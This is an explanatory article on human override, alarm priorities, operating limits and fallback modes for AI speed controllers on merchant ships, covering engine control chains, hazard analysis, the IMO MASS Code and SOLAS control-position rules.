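# Human override, alarm priorities and fallback modes for AI control of ship propulsion

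## How a speed order reaches the engine, and where an AI controller fits

AI control of ship propulsion means using software, some of it based on machine learning, to set a merchant ship's speed by sending orders to the equipment that controls its main engine. For decades, an officer has given those orders by hand with a lever on the bridge. Ships with the new software generally still have a crew, who remain responsible for the speed. The crew need a way to take back control, alarms ranked so that the urgent ones stand out, and a simpler way to run the engine when the software fails or they no longer trust it. Designers of these safeguards start with the existing machinery, because the software is added to a chain of equipment that engine makers designed for a person using a lever.

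Owners buy the software mainly to save fuel. In calm water the power a propeller absorbs rises roughly with the cube of its rotational speed, so a ship that turns its propeller 10% slower needs about 27% less power (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). The passage takes longer, so the fuel saving over the same distance is about 19%. Because of the cube relationship, a ship that runs fast for half the passage time and slowly for the other half also burns more than one that holds the average speed throughout. The promised saving therefore comes partly from choosing a better speed and partly from holding it steady.

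### From the lever to the fuel valves

Most large cargo ships have a slow-speed diesel, a two-stroke engine that turns the propeller directly, without a gearbox. As such a ship leaves port, the officer might move the lever from half ahead to full ahead.

The lever descends from the engine telegraph, a dial that passed orders to engineers, who then worked the engine themselves. Moving the modern lever both signals the order and sets the speed. The unit in Kongsberg Maritime's *AutoChief 600 Lever Telegraph Unit (LTU11)* (2013) has 11 marked positions: five ahead, from dead slow to navigation full, five astern, and stop. The officer can also leave the lever between two marks or fine-tune the order on a touch screen. A sub-telegraph shows the engineers whether the ship is at sea, on stand-by or finished with the engine, so they know how much power the bridge may want.

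The speed order goes from the lever to the propulsion control system, which carries it to the engine and applies load limits. Manufacturers often call this the remote control system. Before the engine starts, the system also collects signals that the engine is ready. MAN Energy Solutions, the engine designer since renamed Everllence, includes the state of the fuel oil, lubricating oil and cooling water systems among these signals.

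The order then goes to the governor, which measures the shaft speed and adds or cuts fuel until the speed matches the order. Limiters cap the fuel the governor can add. In Kongsberg Maritime's *AutoChief 600*, one limiter keeps the fuel within what can burn in the scavenge air, the air blown into the cylinders. Another limits torque, the twisting load on the shaft. Engineers can also set a lower cap by hand, called the "chief limiter". The company's older *Digital Governor Unit* (2007) also avoids running the engine in the barred speed range, the speeds at which vibration could damage the shafting. Nabtesco's *MG-800 Digital Governor System* has a rough-weather mode for seas in which the load on the propeller rises and falls.

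In a system like Nabtesco's, the governor drives an actuator that moves the engine's fuel control. On MAN's electronically controlled engines, the governor is a function of the engine control unit. Two such units run in parallel, and if one fails, the other takes over without interruption. The active unit sends commands to a smaller controller on each cylinder, which works the valves that control fuel injection. When the officer orders full ahead, each cylinder receives more fuel. If one cylinder's controller fails, only that cylinder stops firing. MAN's design requirement is that no single failure related to the system may stop the engine, though some failures do reduce its power.

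An order can specify revolutions, engine power or ship speed. In a rising headwind, a governor that holds revolutions constant adds fuel, but the ship still loses some speed. Kongsberg's optional constant power mode keeps the engine's output steady and lets the revolutions vary. A controller that holds the ship's speed has to keep raising the engine's output as the weather worsens, until a limiter stops it. Holding ship speed therefore exposes the engine to bad weather more than holding revolutions or power does.

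With a controllable-pitch propeller, the blades turn on the hub, so the crew can alter the thrust, or go astern, without changing the engine's direction of rotation. The control system converts each lever order into a blade pitch and an engine speed, usually by a stored relationship called a combinator curve. With electric propulsion, the order goes to a drive that feeds a motor, and the motor can use only the power that the running generators can spare. If the order needs more, another generator has to start first.

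Speed and electricity supply are similarly linked on some diesel ships, where a shaft generator takes its power from the main engine. MAN allows the crew to connect or disconnect the generator only at engine speeds that keep the electrical frequency within limits. Software that slows the ship to save fuel may also change the source of the ship's electricity.

### Bridge, engine control room and local stand

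The crew can control the engine from the bridge, from the engine control room (ECR) or from a stand beside the engine. Many ships also have levers on the bridge wings, the outer ends of the bridge, for berthing. Only one position has command at a time, and the crew follow a transfer procedure to pass command between the bridge and the ECR.

Engineers monitor and control the machinery from the engine control room (ECR). On many ships it is empty for part of the day. These ships have unattended machinery spaces, which are designed to run for periods with no engineer present, and alarms go to the duty engineer wherever that person is. At night on such a ship, the officer on the bridge may be the only person awake who can see what a speed controller is doing.

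Local control means operating the engine from the stand beside it, without the remote control system. According to Knowledge of Sea's *Main Engine Manoeuvring Control*, a text for marine engineers, the local stand always has priority, and an engineer there can take control without waiting for another position to release it. On MAN's electronic engines the stand is a panel, normally mounted on the engine, from which an engineer can start, stop and reverse the engine and set its speed.

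That panel replaces the older console on the engine's side, and its orders still pass through the engine's own control units. Switching to local control on such an engine therefore bypasses the bridge equipment and any speed controller connected there, but not the engine's electronics. This helps a crew who distrust the speed controller, but if the engine control units are malfunctioning, the same fault may affect local control.

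### Why control, alarm and safety systems stand apart

Two other systems monitor the engine. The alarm system alerts the crew when a measurement such as temperature or pressure passes its normal limit. The safety system acts automatically, either reducing the engine's load (a slow-down) or stopping the engine (a shutdown). A typical reason for a shutdown is overspeed, in which the engine runs faster than its parts can withstand.

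Overspeed protection and alarms should be separate from the speed control. Suppose a fault in the speed control drives the engine towards overspeed. If the overspeed protection used the same computer and speed sensor, the same fault could disable it too. The alarm might also fail at that moment, leaving the crew without warning.

The US Coast Guard's *Reliability and Safety Criteria, All Automated Vital Systems*, published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires the primary control, alternate control, safety control and alarm systems of any vital system to be independent of each other, with some exceptions, including for sensors. A single failure must not prevent the crew from sustaining or restoring the vital system's operation. Each system must also be failsafe, meaning that when it fails, it goes to the state with the least critical consequence. For a ship's engine,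 that state is not always "stopped", because stopping is safe for the bearings but can be very dangerous in a narrow channel.

In practice the separation is only partial. MAN Energy Solutions describes an alarm system with no direct effect on the engine's controls and a safety system with its own sensors, but some of the alarm sensors also feed the slow-down request. A faulty alarm sensor can therefore reduce power on a healthy engine. Separation between suppliers is weaker still. DNV, a classification society that sets technical rules for ships and surveys ships against them, lists remote control, safety protection, speed governing and the telegraph as functions of a single product family, Kongsberg's AutoChief range. Kongsberg Maritime's *Propulsion Control System AutoChief 600* describes the safety system as both stand-alone and fully integrated, with the bridge wing's emergency stop wired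 directly to it, independently of the control panel. Systems from one maker can still be independent if their failure paths stay separate, which needs checking on the drawings of the particular ship.

### Where the software connects

A speed controller is software that decides the ship's speed, engine revolutions or power and sends the order to the propulsion control system. An AI speed controller is one that uses a learned model. Its orders normally enter at the top of the chain, at the same point as orders from the lever. For example, DNV's certificate for another Kongsberg product, a remote control system for thrusters, lists both manual lever control and a "speed pilot" mode, which takes its input from an external speed pilot.

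With this connection, the load limits, the governor and the safety system all remain downstream of the software, and they protect the engine by treating software orders much as they treat lever orders. For example, the US rule on bridge control does not allow the lever (the "control device" in the eCFR) to move at a rate that overloads the machinery, and a system that ramps lever orders can ramp software orders too.

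The safety system protects the ship much less than it protects the engine, because it responds to conditions measured on the engine. Oil pressure would be normal while the ship headed for a crowded anchorage at 14 knots. No limiter described above would catch an order that suits the engine but is wrong for the traffic, water depth or weather. Only the limits placed on the controller itself and the people on the bridge remain to catch such an order.

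How much is left to those people depends on which controls the product's software can move, and it is hard to tell products apart on this point from the sales language.

Some AI products only advise the crew. DeepSea Technologies, a maritime AI company in the Nabtesco group, sells Pythia, which plans routes and speeds, and Cassandra, which models how a particular ship's fuel use varies with speed and weather. When these are used alone, someone on board has to change the engine setting, so a wrong recommendation does no harm until a person acts on it. But crews often do not act on good recommendations either. DeepSea Technologies' *HyperPilot* reports about 40% compliance with optimal speeds when crews execute the plan by hand, and roughly 90–100% with automation. These are the vendor's figures, and officers may have had good reasons to depart from the plan.

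HyperPilot takes a route and speed plan from Pythia, breaks it into a speed instruction for each leg between waypoints, and sends the instructions to the ship's speed pilot unit, which adjusts the main engine. The captain supervises the system, which raises alerts when performance differs from what was expected and disengages if the ship goes off course, off schedule or outside safe operating parameters. Machine learning is used mostly in the planning, while the part connected to the propulsion control system looks up the speed for the ship's current position.

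The company's accounts differ on who makes the plan. When it announced DNV's type approval of the product, DeepSea Technologies (2024) said the product follows the officers' own route and speed plans. On its current product page, the company describes teams ashore optimising the speeds and sending them to the ship by satellite for direct execution. Officers know a plan they made themselves. If they are instead supervising one made ashore, the shipowner needs to decide whether the captain must accept each new plan before the engine follows it.

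Nabtesco's Telegraph Agent has the narrower job of controlling main engine output to match the revolutions, power or speed that the crew specify. On the car carrier *Malaysia Grace*, the owner combined it with Cassandra, which helps people choose that target. The crew supervise while the automation holds the target, much as cruise control does in a car. Ship Management International's *Nabtesco combines Telegraph Agent and Cassandra to deliver unmatched fuel optimisation* reports that the combination cut fuel consumption by 3.4%.

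According to the American classification society ABS (2025), HiNAS Control, from HD Hyundai's subsidiary Avikus, suggests an optimal route and speed and automatically controls steering as well as revolutions for route tracking, collision avoidance and fuel saving. *Avikus maritime self-piloting internationally certified* (Payne, 2026) describes it as combining perception, decision-making and control. On a normally crewed ship, the officer of the watch supervises it and has to judge changes of speed and course together, since the software may have made one because of the other.

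It is also spreading quickly. The shipping company HMM agreed in January 2026 to put it on 40 ships. The Maritime Executive's *HMM and HD Hyundai's Avikus Sign Landmark Deal for Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reports agreements for more than 100 units on large commercial ships, while Ship & Bunker's *Avikus to Supply Autonomous Navigation System to 40 HMM Vessels* (2026) reports more than 100 retrofit installations. It is safer to read the figure as agreements, because contracts are signed some time before the systems are working.

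The fuel savings reported for these products are not directly comparable. DeepSea claims that HyperPilot saves 2.8% on top of what optimisation already saves. Nabtesco's 3.4% covers advice and automatic control together, on one ship. Avikus's chief executive cites 4 to 5%. ABS issued Avikus a certificate, but it covers the framework Avikus developed to predict savings, which ABS reviewed against existing international standards. All three figures come from companies selling the products. The cube law makes them plausible, but they are a poor reason to accept a weaker override.

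Some automation systems control more than the speed order. HD Hyundai's VesselWise, for carriers of liquefied natural gas, coordinates propulsion with other machinery: air lubrication (a layer of bubbles under the hull), wind-assisted propulsion, shaft power take-off and generator engines. ABS (2025) gave it approval in principle, which is a review of the concept, and called it semi-autonomous. In the same announcement, an HD Hyundai research director described "true self-control without crew intervention" and planned demonstrations on ships in 2026. Those two descriptions imply different jobs for the engineers. Engineers who take over from such a system also have to take over several machines at once, each of which the software may have set to suit the others.

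The phrase "AI-based engine automation" can also refer to equipment that monitors the ship but doesn't set its speed. HD Hyundai used it for the equipment on a 180,000-ton bulk carrier delivered in 2023. According to *Newbuild Bulk Carrier Features World's First AI-Based Engine Automation System* (Schuler, 2023), one part diagnoses the condition of engines, compressors and pumps, and the other uses onboard cameras to detect emergencies such as fire. The engineers receive the findings and decide what to do, so the equipment affects propulsion mainly by adding alarms.

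### Which rules apply

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) is the basic treaty on ship safety. Its chapter II-1 covers machinery, including controls, alarms and automatic protection for engines that run with no engineer present. It also requires ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a recognised classification society. DNV, one of these societies, requires a certificate for each propulsion control system delivered, even if the system has type approval. All these requirements still apply when a speed controller is added.

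The newest instrument is the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026, with effect from 1 July. The Code is non-mandatory and supplements SOLAS. It leaves overall responsibility for the ship with the master at all times, even when the master is ashore.

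IMO (2026) plans to develop a mandatory version of the voluntary Code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. That schedule looks uncertain. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought 2032 unrealistic and suggested 2036, and that the working group called the date ambitious. The mandatory text is supposed to draw on an "experience-building phase", in which governments report how the voluntary Code works in practice. The working group ran out of time to discuss a framework for that phase, so it left the framework, the reporting template and the data repository to the committee's next session, MSC 112. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the meeting dates as 14 to 18 December 2026. As of 5 December, MSC 112 has not yet met, and governments have no agreed form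 in which to report experience with the Code.

The Code may not apply to a crewed ship with an AI speed controller. Paragraph 3 of the preamble states that "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS". Under Chapter 2, the Code applies to SOLAS cargo ships with systems that enable autonomous or remote operation only when the Administration (the flag state's maritime authority) deems compliance with other instruments "impracticable or insufficient". A flag state has little reason to reach that finding for a ship with a full crew, a working lever and valid SOLAS certificates.

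The same paragraph 3 also supports the opposite reading, because it identifies a MASS by autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces functions the crew would otherwise perform, and choosing the speed is one of those functions. Under chapter 4, a process is autonomous if its designers built and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. Having a crew on board doesn't rule this reading out, since chapter 2 says the provisions should be implemented for individual autonomous functions even where people handle the others. On that reading, HiNAS Control is a much stronger candidate than Telegraph Agent, which holds a value the crew chose and so resembles a governor. HyperPilot falls somewhere between them, depending on whether the officers accept the plan before the software executes it.

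The flag state decides whether a ship falls under the Code, so an owner should ask before installation. A ship under the Code needs a MASS Safety Certificate, with an accompanying record of its concept of operations, who or what performs each task, and where existing regulations leave gaps.

The Code provides useful definitions even for ships it does not cover. The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which one system, such as the speed controller, can work as intended. The operational envelope (OE) describes the capabilities and limitations of the whole ship under autonomous or remote operation. A speed controller can leave its ODD, for instance in heavy weather, while the ship remains well within its OE under manual control.

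IMO defines "override" as taking over control of functions that are under autonomous or remote operation (control override). Marine engineers also use the word for cancelling or delaying an automatic slow-down or shutdown (protection override). A button marked only "override" could therefore either put a person in charge of the speed or keep the engine running in a condition that may destroy it.

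## Setting the limits within which the controller may act

Designers have to decide which speed orders the software may give, and what will stop a bad one, before they design an override or an alarm. Section 8.3 of IMO's MASS Code bases the operational design domain (ODD) of each autonomous function on a risk assessment, so designers look for harmful orders first and then set the limits. Under Chapter 7, they should eliminate hazards wherever possible and cover the rest mainly with independent layers of protection, in proportion to the risk. The same sequence also suits a crewed ship outside the Code.

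### Finding the harmful orders

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), one of the methods mentioned in chapter 7 of the Code, treats safety as a problem of control. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) stress that accidents can happen when no component has failed. Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

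Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, draws such a system as a loop. A controller sends commands to a process, receives feedback, and uses it to update a process model, its record of the process's state. The lander's process model was wrong, and the command followed logically from it. A speed controller's process model might include the ship's speed, shaft revolutions, weather and position on the route, and any of these can be wrong too.

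One example is a cargo ship that normally cruises at 14 knots and 80 revolutions per minute (rpm), with a fixed-pitch propeller and an engine rated at 95 rpm. The analysis begins with the losses to prevent: death or injury, collision, grounding, and damage to the engine or shaft. It then lists the hazards, which are the conditions that can lead to those losses. The ship might be moving too fast for the traffic, visibility or depth, or too slowly to steer, or the engine might be running outside its load limits.

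The analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. This controller gives only one kind, the speed order. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four possibilities: a necessary command is missing, an unsafe command is given, its timing is wrong, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. The table applies them to the sample ship.

| Problem with the order | Example | Resulting constraint |
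|---|---|---|
| Not given | The ship enters fog and no order to slow down follows | The controller may run only in good visibility |
| Given when unsafe | The controller speeds up to recover its schedule while another ship is trying to keep clear | The controller may not change speed for fuel or schedule when another ship is close |
| Given too late | The order to slow down comes after the ship has reached shallow water | The controller must check the depth ahead, not just under the hull |
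| Held too long | The data link fails and the last order stays in force | The propulsion control system must reject an order that the controller does not keep renewing |
| Stopped too soon | The revolutions stop rising inside the barred speed range | No order may leave the shaft turning in that range |

When one of two ships has to keep out of the way, the international collision regulations require the other to keep her course and speed. In the example of speeding up near another ship, a rise of 4 rpm could break this rule without straining the engine.

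In the last step, the analysts look for causes. The controller may have no traffic data, the radar may have missed a small vessel, or the officer may wrongly assume that the software allows for traffic. To address the last of these causes, the analysts add the constraint that the bridge display must show which conditions the controller takes into account.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take each component in turn, list the ways it can fail and trace the effects. For the speed log, which measures the ship's speed through the water, they would list a dead signal, a frozen reading and a reading that drifts low. They might also discover that one power supply feeds both of the governor's speed sensors. FMEA is good at finding such weaknesses, but it misses cases where every component works and a propulsion order is still wrong.

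STPA includes component failures but gives no probabilities, so it does not show which hazards are most likely. It also depends on what the analysts include in the control loop. If they leave out the office ashore that sends the speed plans, they will miss that office's mistakes. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, at lower cost, but Leveson developed the method and so is not a neutral judge of it. For a speed controller, it makes sense to use STPA to write the constraints and FMEA to check the equipment that enforces them.

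The Code also refers to the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) of the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). RBAT starts from the functions that a ship automates and identifies what could go wrong with each. It then rates the risk by the severity of the outcome and the strength of the independent layers that would prevent it. This makes RBAT useful for deciding whether a hazard needs another layer.

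### Engine limits that hold whatever the software orders

The engine itself sets some of the limits. Engine makers publish a load diagram, which shows the combinations of power and speed that an engine can sustain. MAN Energy Solutions' *Engine layout and load diagram* (2024) limits continuous power to 100% of the rated value. The maximum continuous speed is 105 to 110% of the rated speed, depending on how the owner has rated the engine and on shaft vibration. The engine may run in an overload area beyond these continuous limits for one hour in every twelve.

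**Torque limit.** Power is torque multiplied by rotational speed, so an engine turning slowly can reach its torque limit well below full power. MAN Energy Solutions attributes this limit mainly to heat in the engine. In *Marine Diesel Engine Control to meet Emission Requirements and Maintain Maneuverability*, Nielsen, Blanke and colleagues (2018) add that raising power too fast for the shaft speed can overload the shaft bearings. The governor therefore caps the fuel, whatever speed the bridge or the software orders.

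How soon the engine reaches the cap depends on the sea and the hull. Everllence's *Propeller layout and engine matching with margins* (2025) recommends matching the engine to a propeller that turns 4 to 7% faster, for the same power, when the hull is clean and the sea calm. Under the cube law, a rough sea or fouled hull that uses up a 5% margin raises the power needed at the same revolutions by about 16% (1.05³ ≈ 1.16). For a ship starting from rest, MAN Energy Solutions' *Basic principles of ship propulsion* puts the increase at roughly 60 to 100%, because the propeller is turning while the ship is not yet moving through the water.

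**Scavenge-air limit.** At low load the usual constraint is air. The exhaust drives the turbocharger, which needs time to speed up before it can supply more air, and fuel injected in the meantime burns badly and makes smoke. Traditional governors read the permitted fuel from a fixed function of the scavenge-air pressure. Nielsen and colleagues describe a newer limit based on the air in the cylinder:

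Y ≤ m_air / (m_fuel × λ)

Here Y is the amount of fuel per injection as a fraction of the full-load amount, m_air is the mass of trapped air, m_fuel is the full-load mass of fuel, and λ is the lowest acceptable ratio of air to fuel.

This limit failed on a ship that recirculated exhaust gas to reduce emissions. During a speed increase, the ship gave off thick black smoke for 45 seconds. Recirculation had cut the oxygen in the scavenge air from 21% to between 16 and 18%, but the formula assumed ordinary air. No part had broken, so an FMEA could easily have missed the problem. After the researchers based the limit on oxygen, steps from 35 to 50 rpm raised peak exhaust opacity by 5 percentage points, compared with 70 without the limiter.

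**Load-up programme.** The engine's metal parts need time to warm up and cool down evenly, so WinGD's *Marine Installation Manual* (2023), for a large slow-speed engine, limits how fast power may rise or fall. On engines of that size, the final climb to full sea power commonly takes tens of minutes. Smaller engines respond faster but still need a ramp. *Operating Ranges*, from a guide to a medium-speed engine, requires automatic limits on the rate of loading. It also requires that, in normal operation, a drop from full load to zero take at least 15 seconds.

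In the **barred speed range**, the engine's firing impulses match a natural frequency of the shaft, which then twists back and forth with damaging force (torsional vibration). The shaft has to pass through this range quickly. Riviera's *How the right torsional damper can mitigate transient stresses* gives five seconds as a rule of thumb, but the permitted time depends on the ship. Under a formula that DNV GL (now DNV) introduced in 2018, the article's six-cylinder example may take 6.3 seconds. Another example, in DNV GL's *Increased risk of shaft fatigue*, has lower stress in the shaft and may take 26 seconds.

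Passing quickly through the barred speed range takes spare power. Both DNV GL and MAN Energy Solutions want at least 10% more engine power at the top of the range than the propeller needs with the ship at a standstill. MAN also advises against a range that extends above 60% of engine speed. Newer ships have more trouble meeting these targets. According to ABS's *Finding a Workaround*, ships used to pass through the range within a few seconds, before energy-efficiency rules led to engines with smaller power margins.

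Software could add to the wear by crossing the range more often. DNV GL based its formula on ten crossings a week for 25 years, or about 13,000. A controller that crossed ten times a day while searching for the cheapest speed would reach that number in about three and a half years. Each crossing could meet the time limit even as the total exceeded the number the designers had allowed for.

MAN Energy Solutions warns that in very rough seas, a ship without enough spare power may be unable to get above the barred range, so the crew have to stay below it and go even slower. A controller that dropped below the range in a gale to save fuel might leave the crew unable to speed up again until the weather eased.

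### A sample operational design domain

The ODD sets narrower limits than the engine's own. The table gives an ODD for the sample ship, assuming a barred range of 46 to 54 rpm. The figures are illustrative, and each owner would have to derive their own from the hazard analysis and the engine maker's documents.

| Condition | Sample limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutions | 60 to 84 rpm | Keeps the software above the barred range and close to normal cruising speed |
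| Rate of change | 1 rpm per minute | Keeps changes gentle and gives the officer time to notice them |
| Weather | Waves up to 3 m, wind up to Beaufort force 6 | Propeller load swings in heavy seas, and a learned model may have little data from them |
| Traffic and visibility | No ship expected to pass within 2 nautical miles in the next 30 minutes; visibility over 5 miles | Leaves speed near other ships to the officer |
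| Water depth | At least five times the ship's draught, now and for the next hour | Shallow water adds resistance and makes a moving ship sit lower |
| Sensor quality | Log and satellite speeds within 2 knots of each other; shaft-speed sensors within 1 rpm; no stale data | Catches large errors, frozen values and lost signals |
| Engine condition | Engine warm, all cylinders firing, no slow-down active, no limiter cancelled | The other limits assume a healthy engine with its protection in place |

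The limits on revolutions and rate of change restrict the orders themselves, so a simple device can enforce them whatever the software does. The other limits restrict when the controller may run, and they work only if something detects that conditions have changed. Under IMO's Code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its ODD. A controller without depth or traffic data cannot do this for the rows that depend on that data. The designer has to connect the data or substitute something the controller can measure, such as the ship's position relative to a charted boundary around the open sea.

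Under the Code, the design documents should also cover foreseeable malfunctions, the extent of human interaction and the conditions for switching the system on. When a controller leaves its ODD, the ship enters what the Code calls a degraded state, and the fallback modes determine what happens next.

### How a false reading can call for 42% more power

Suppose the controller must hold 14 knots, which takes 80 rpm in calm water. Marine growth then partly blocks the speed log, and it reads 11% low, showing 12.4 knots. The controller raises the revolutions until the log shows 14 knots again. Ship speed is roughly proportional to revolutions, so that takes 90 rpm, and the ship is then actually making almost 15.8 knots.

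Under the cube law, the ratio of the new power to the old is:

(90 / 80)³ = 1.125³ ≈ 1.42

An 11% error in one reading has therefore led to an order for about 42% more power. The true figure could be higher, because waves made by the hull add resistance as a ship goes faster. For a product tanker at 15 knots, MAN Energy Solutions gives an exponent of 3.6 on ship speed instead of 3, so the same 12.5% rise in speed would need about 53% more power.

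If the propeller takes the engine's full rated power at 95 rpm, the load rises from 60% to 85% and the torque from 71% to 90%, both within the continuous limits. The load-up programme slows the change, and the torque and scavenge-air limiters may trim the fuel, but the engine still reaches 90 rpm. The sensor check does not catch the fault either, because the log and satellite speeds differ by less than 2 knots, a difference that a following current could also produce. A tighter tolerance would catch the fault but would also shut the controller off in real currents.

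A fixed cap on revolutions in the propulsion control system stops this order. With the cap at 84 rpm, power rises by 16% instead of 42%, and the ship reaches 14.7 knots. The fault does not affect the cap because the cap uses shaft speed and no data from the log.

In a storm, the engine's torque limiter would block the same order. If wind and waves raised the power needed at any given revolutions by 20%, 90 rpm would take 102% of rated power and 108% of rated torque, so the limiter would hold the engine below 90 rpm. Because this protection depends on the extra load, it can be absent on a calm day.

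A different limiter is needed when the log is correct but the governor's shaft-speed signal reads 11% low. The order remains 80 rpm, and the governor adds fuel until the signal reads 80 rpm, at which point the shaft is turning at 90 rpm. A revolution cap that uses the same signal has no effect, and overspeed protection does not act because 90 rpm is below the engine's rated speed.

A cap on fuel works here because it does not rely on the speed signal. Fuel per injection is roughly proportional to torque, which rises with the square of the revolutions. A cap 10% above the normal amount at 80 rpm would therefore hold the shaft to about 84 rpm (80 × √1.10). The "chief limiter" on Kongsberg Maritime's AutoChief 600 can cap both fuel and revolutions. The system also has redundant speed sensors, so a disagreement between them could reveal the fault.

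### Simple limits around a learned model

A learned model turns many inputs into one speed order, and no test programme can try every combination of those inputs. The order itself is a single number, which is easy to restrict:

permitted order = the requested order, but never below 60 or above 84 rpm, and never changing by more than 1 rpm per minute

An engineer can check this rule completely without knowing how the model works. The rule still holds after the supplier retrains the model, although the Code calls for repeating the affected part of the risk assessment when a system changes. An officer can remember it, and so will know that something is wrong if the software appears to be running the engine at 88 rpm.

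The rule needs to run outside the computer that runs the model, and the model must not be able to change it. The crew must still be able to override some engine limits. On the AutoChief 600, they can cancel limiters from each control position, which may matter when they need all available power to avoid a collision. The speed controller should disengage when they cancel limiters, because the case for trusting it depends on those limiters working.

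Fixed limits can be too cautious. Nielsen and colleagues report that the traditional scavenge-air limiter gets little or no tuning for the particular engine and makes acceleration from low load slower than necessary. MAN introduced the newer air-based limit to recover some of that performance. Excess caution is much less of a problem in a band that applies only to the software, because an officer using the lever still has the full range and the owner loses only the fuel savings the controller might have made outside the band.

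The more serious weakness is that no engine limit takes traffic into account. Suppose the sample ship has to keep her course and speed while another vessel passes clear, and the controller reduces from 80 to 76 rpm to avoid arriving early. The change takes four minutes and is gentle on the engine, but it may be dangerous because the other ship's officer planned a manoeuvre around a steady speed. The traffic limit in the ODD should prevent the order, but it can do so only if the system has detected the other vessel.

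Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) found in *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, written for EMSA, that a system that fails to detect an object also fails to raise an alarm about it, so the human supervisor gets no prompt to look. They studied unmanned ships, with one navigator ashore supervising three at once. An officer on the bridge has only one ship to watch and can look out of the window, but may look less often if the software seems to be working well.

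The study recommends several independent types of detection system, which would make a missed vessel less likely. Safe speed would still not be a fixed number, because under the collision regulations the officer must weigh visibility, traffic density, the ship's stopping distance and the depth of water together, and the safe speed can change within minutes.

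## Giving the crew an override that works

Because the safe speed can change within minutes, the officer must be able to take control of the engine from the software just as quickly. On a ship with a speed controller, an override can mean anything from refusing a single order to stopping the engine.

### Five ways to take control

The table starts with the action that removes the least equipment from the control chain. The second column gives a sensible choice of who may take each action, but each company decides this in its own procedures.

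| Action | Who takes it | What it bypasses | Failures it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject an order | Officer of the watch | Only that order; the controller keeps running | A bad order from software that otherwise works |
| Disengage the speed controller | Officer of the watch | The controller and any plan sent from ashore | Any fault in the controller, if the disconnection happens outside its computer |
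| Transfer control to the ECR | Engineer in the ECR, by agreement with the bridge | The bridge levers, and the controller if its orders enter there | Faults on the bridge, but usually not faults in the propulsion control system that both positions share |
| Go to local control | Engineer beside the engine | The whole propulsion control system | Any fault in that system; on an electronic engine, not faults in the engine control units |
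| Emergency stop | Officer on the bridge, or an engineer | Everything that sets the speed | Faults in the bridge control system, at the cost of all thrust |

An officer can reject an order only if it appears on the display before the engine follows it. Suppose the controller proposes slowing the sample ship from 80 to 76 rpm to avoid arriving early. It could wait for the officer to accept, or count down and carry out the order unless the officer objects. The countdown is less trouble on a quiet night, but an officer busy with traffic may let it run out without considering the order. Approving every small correction would be tiresome, so a reasonable compromise is to require the officer to accept each new plan or target speed and let the controller make small adjustments around it.

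Under IMO's MASS Code, an autonomous navigation system should not be able to use a voyage plan, or a change to one, until the master has approved it. An owner could apply the same rule to speed plans sent from shore.

After an officer rejects a speed change, the controller should also hold the present speed until the officer releases the hold. Otherwise, a controller that recalculates every minute may propose 76 rpm again a minute later, and an officer who has refused it five times may accept it the sixth time.

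Disengaging the controller matters most in practice, because the officer can do it alone from the bridge. The lever should be the main way to do it, because officers reach for it in an emergency. A separate button is useful for switching the software off without changing speed. In both cases, the propulsion control system has to disconnect the controller itself. If the button only sends the speed controller a request to disengage, it will not work when the controller's computer has frozen, which is one of the main reasons to press it.

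Transferring control to the ECR takes longer. On a ship with an unattended machinery space, the officer may first have to wake the duty engineer. Selecting the ECR should also cut off the software, but it may not if the supplier connected the controller directly to the propulsion control system instead of through the bridge position. This needs to be checked on the drawings. Engineers who have control, in the ECR or beside the engine, cannot see the traffic and depend on the bridge for speed orders.

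The emergency stop shuts the engine down quickly, but it is a poor way to slow the ship because it removes all thrust. A loaded cargo ship keeps moving for a long way after its engine stops, and the rudder loses much of its effect without the flow from the propeller. With a fixed-pitch propeller, the crew also have to restart the engine before they can go astern. The emergency stop is appropriate when the engine is driving the ship into danger and no longer responds to the lever.

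### The SOLAS rules on control positions

SOLAS chapter II-1 sets out where the crew may control the engine from. Regulation 31 includes rules for bridge control when the machinery space is manned, and regulation 49 covers unattended spaces. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Automated Main and Auxiliary Machinery; Supplemental Guidance on* (1984) reprints both as they took effect that September. New Zealand's 1989 rules, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Maritime Safety Regulations*, repeat regulation 49 almost word for word. IMO has amended SOLAS since then, so designers should work from the current edition. The regulations do not give their reasons, but most are clear from the machinery.

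The officer must have full control of speed and direction of thrust from the bridge in all sailing conditions. An installation that also limited the officer to the software's 60 to 84 rpm band would break this rule.

SOLAS allows remote control from only one location at a time. If the bridge and the engine control room could both send orders, the engine might receive 80 rpm from one lever and 50 rpm from the other, and the result would look like a fault to the person at each lever. SOLAS does allow interconnected positions within a location, such as levers in the middle of the bridge and on its wings.

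Each location needs an indicator showing which one is in control. Without it, an engineer could not tell whether moving the ECR lever would have any effect, and the people in each place might assume the others were handling the engine. This indicator is not enough when a speed controller is fitted, because it may read "bridge" whether an officer is using the lever or the software is sending orders through the bridge connection. A second indicator in both places should show whether a person or the software is setting the speed. SOLAS already requires the engineers' control position to show the orders coming from the bridge, so the addition is small.

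The crew can transfer control between the bridge and the machinery spaces only from the machinery space or the engine control room. Engineers there know whether the engine is ready and whether anyone is working on it, so a bridge officer, who cannot see the engine, should not be able to take control from them. The rule also prevents the officer from transferring control to an empty control room.

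Thrust must not change significantly when the crew transfers control from one position to another. Crews often do this while preparing to berth, when an unexpected burst of thrust could push the ship into the quay.

The bridge must have an emergency stop that is independent of the bridge control system, because an officer is most likely to need it when that system has failed with the engine running.

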